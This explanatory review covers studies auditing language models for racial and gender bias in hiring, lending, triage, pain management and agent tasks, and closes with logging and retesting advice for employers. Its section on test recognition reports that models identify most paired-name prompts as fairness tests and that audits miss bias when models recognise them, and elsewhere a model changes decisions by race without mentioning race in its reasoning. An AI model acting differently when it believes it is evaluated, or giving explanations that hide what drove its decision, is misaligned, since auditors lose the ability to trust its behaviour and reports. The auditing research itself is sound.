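Earlier audits had disagreed about whether models favour or penalise minorities, perhaps because they questioned the models in different formats. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models written appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side.

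In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They used five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For each type of decision, they gave each of 12 fictional profiles 40 names, five for every combination of sex and four racial groups. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including later checks.

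Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in total. For each decision and format, they compared three racial groups with White applicants, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These are the hiring results for Black applicants compared with White applicants. Positive figures favour Black applicants.

| Format | Estimated gap (95% interval) | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
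|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.064 points |
| Yes-or-no shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2) | 0.5 percentage points |
| Ranking of four, original sample | +0.03 positions (−0.15 to 0.20) | 0.25 positions |
| Ranking of four, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) | 0.074 positions |

The ratings are compatible with a small advantage for Black applicants, about half the size of the one Lukk reported. The original ranking test was too small to rule out Lukk's largest ranking penalty, 0.067 positions, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of four after seeing the first result. The larger sample rules out a gap of that size in hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest detectable ranking gaps were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so the tests could miss a penalty of 0.067.

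To test whether their method could detect a disparity, the researchers added artificial ones to the triage rankings. The method estimated added disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The method therefore detected the large disparities but not the small ones, which are the size in dispute.

In the shortlisting test, each racial group received 600 decisions, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about one decision. Names hardly ever changed the answer, but that may be because few of the 12 profiles were close calls. An employer with hundreds of similar applicants might see a larger effect. Most employers also can't interview everyone who ties, and the study didn't test rankings that forbid ties.

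### List order and wording

The largest estimated effect in the study came from a candidate's place in the list. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that list order matters more than demographics.

Position bias is unfair to individuals, but it doesn't favour any group if the order is random. Position bias can create a group disparity that a name swap won't detect if an employer lists applicants alphabetically or by date of application, and groups differ in their surnames or in how early they apply. Longer lists may make this worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (September 2026) found that models doing general choice tasks picked options nearer the start of the list as the number of options grew.

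A scheduling error made rewording the instructions seem to matter even more, because it put Black names on weaker applications. Under one new wording, Black applicants' ratings dropped 0.32 standard deviations below White applicants'. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01. An auditor needs to check that every group's names appear equally often on every application, including in small follow-up tests.

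The wording of a job advert may still affect which candidates a model favours. In September 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reported that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" disadvantaged them.

### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the applicants' names. The models gave all four the same rank. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, they described 89% of the requests as fairness or bias tests. They also ranked the applicants equally, and named a fairness test just as often, when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties could come from recognising the test or from the identical content. In either case, they don't show how the models would rank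 applicants who differ.

The researchers therefore based their ranking results on disguised sets, which mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many sets. The models described only 2% of these as fairness tests. When a multiple-choice question offered "fairness test" as an answer, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets with no demographic comparison, so the question itself was prompting the answer.

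Other studies suggest that an audit can miss bias when the model recognizes the test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants, and the racial gap was $36 when the appeals differed only in the names and $121 when the comparison was disguised. *Value Leakage* (July 2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. That study wasn't about demographic bias, but its finding is a reason to make audit prompts look like ordinary work.

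### Explicit and implicit bias tests

A model can pass a direct test for stereotypes and still reproduce them in an indirect task. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped guesses. For 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed to answer, GPT-4 correctly responded that it couldn't tell.

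They then asked models to match each word in a list with one of two groups. In one answer, GPT-4 matched "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is the sum of the stereotypical shares for the two groups minus one, or 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 in this case. Zero means no association, and 1 means a complete one. In spring 2024, eight models showed stereotypical associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In a related task, GPT-4 had to recommend one of two candidates for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job.

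These scores can depend heavily on a model's settings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, February 2026) repeated the word test with and without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on cut the average score for Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 0.52 to 0.49.

### Hiring tests with realistic context

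Short, artificial prompts may miss gaps that appear in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (June 2025) told models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview applicants. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the prompts included Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants over White applicants by six to nine percentage points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought it back.

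Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Neither reading the models' explanations nor removing names would have solved the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the applicant's race or sex, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. Even on anonymised CVs, some models favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college.

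Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction. Of their 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured White-sounding ones. They describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their only evidence for the older generation is GPT-3.5-turbo.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor measures. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026) found that most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them.

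Newer models can give different answers to the same input. In November 2026, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) ran the same CVs through GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol seven times. On average, a single run left out 30% of the usual top five candidates with Luna and 18% with Sol. When a name or demographic label was added to a top-five CV, the CV dropped off the shortlist in 25–50% of cases with Luna and 4–15% with Sol. An auditor who ran each CV only once could easily mistake run-to-run variation for bias.

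To tell disparity from noise, an auditor should compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six reruns, not with the difference between two. Morla and colleagues prove that even when there is no disparity, the spread across six groups will be about 2.25 times the difference between two reruns, because the highest and lowest of six numbers tend to be further apart than two numbers are.

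### Bias audits of agents

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task for someone, such as booking an appointment. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations. Each group had 20 invented characters, and each character chose between two reasonable actions. In one case, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all the characters in the other political groups did.

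The researchers looked for disparities in 804 combinations of activity and characteristic and kept 506 cases. They rewrote a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant gap, so the 506 cases don't measure how common bias is. Chance alone would have produced at most about 150 cases. When they reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed the same order in 93% and 94% of cases, respectively.

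However, the reruns used the same characters, and a language model had also invented their backgrounds and preferences. Some of the stereotypes may therefore have come from the characters' descriptions. A paired prompt avoids this problem by changing only the group.

The researchers also asked 500 US adults which cases most deserved review. On repeated comparisons, participants agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. Crowds can alert auditors to overlooked cases, but their lack of concern is weak evidence that a case is harmless.

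This study measures how a model plays a member of a group, which may differ from how an agent treats a real user from that group. AgentFairBench comes closer to testing this, because its models make decisions about other people and can ask for more information. In June 2026 it found small effects in hiring, with white male names scoring lowest. But it never ran a tool or returned the information the models requested, so neither study tested an agent doing a complete task.

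### Do the studies disagree?

Parity checks and tests for stereotyping mostly measure different things. A language model can give identical CVs from different groups the same rating, yet still link boys with physics and, when asked to play a conservative, portray someone who prefers paper forms.

The hiring studies are harder to reconcile. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test could detect a gap of half a percentage point, so it would have found gaps as large as the six to nine points that Karvonen and Marks reported. But it used newer models, shorter prompts and only 12 profiles, and any of these could explain the difference. Running both sets of prompts on the same current models would help identify the cause. Vohra and Ravikiran did rerun Lukk's appeals on their own five models. The two estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

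### What to log and retest

An employer should test the exact system it uses, because settings can affect the answers more than who the prompt describes. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models in November 2026. None of 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. But the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

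For each decision, the employer should record the model version and provider, the full prompt, the reasoning and randomness settings, the order of candidates, any tool outputs, the model's raw answer and what a human did with it. Without this record, the employer can't rerun an old decision or tell which change caused a new gap.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider or settings | The full paired test, plus reruns of unchanged applications |
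| Instructions, job advert or company description | The paired test with the new text and the same applications |
| Number or order of candidates | The effect of list position, using shuffled lists |
| Answer format, such as a ranking instead of a score | The paired test in the new format |
| Tools or data sources | What the tools return for each version of an application, as well as the decision |

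The test set should include many borderline cases, several names for each group, and other cues such as colleges. The employer should disguise the comparison, run every prompt several times, and plant a disparity of the smallest size it cares about to check that the test detects it.

Much of this can be automated. In August 2026, staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup described a system that generates CVs and calculates nine fairness measures (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*). A company could run it after each update, but they demonstrated it only on synthetic applicants. One of its borderline warnings concerned the neutral version, which had no demographic change, so a warning needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of bias.

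The employer also needs selection rates for its real applicants, because the paired test would miss a gap like the one caused by career breaks.
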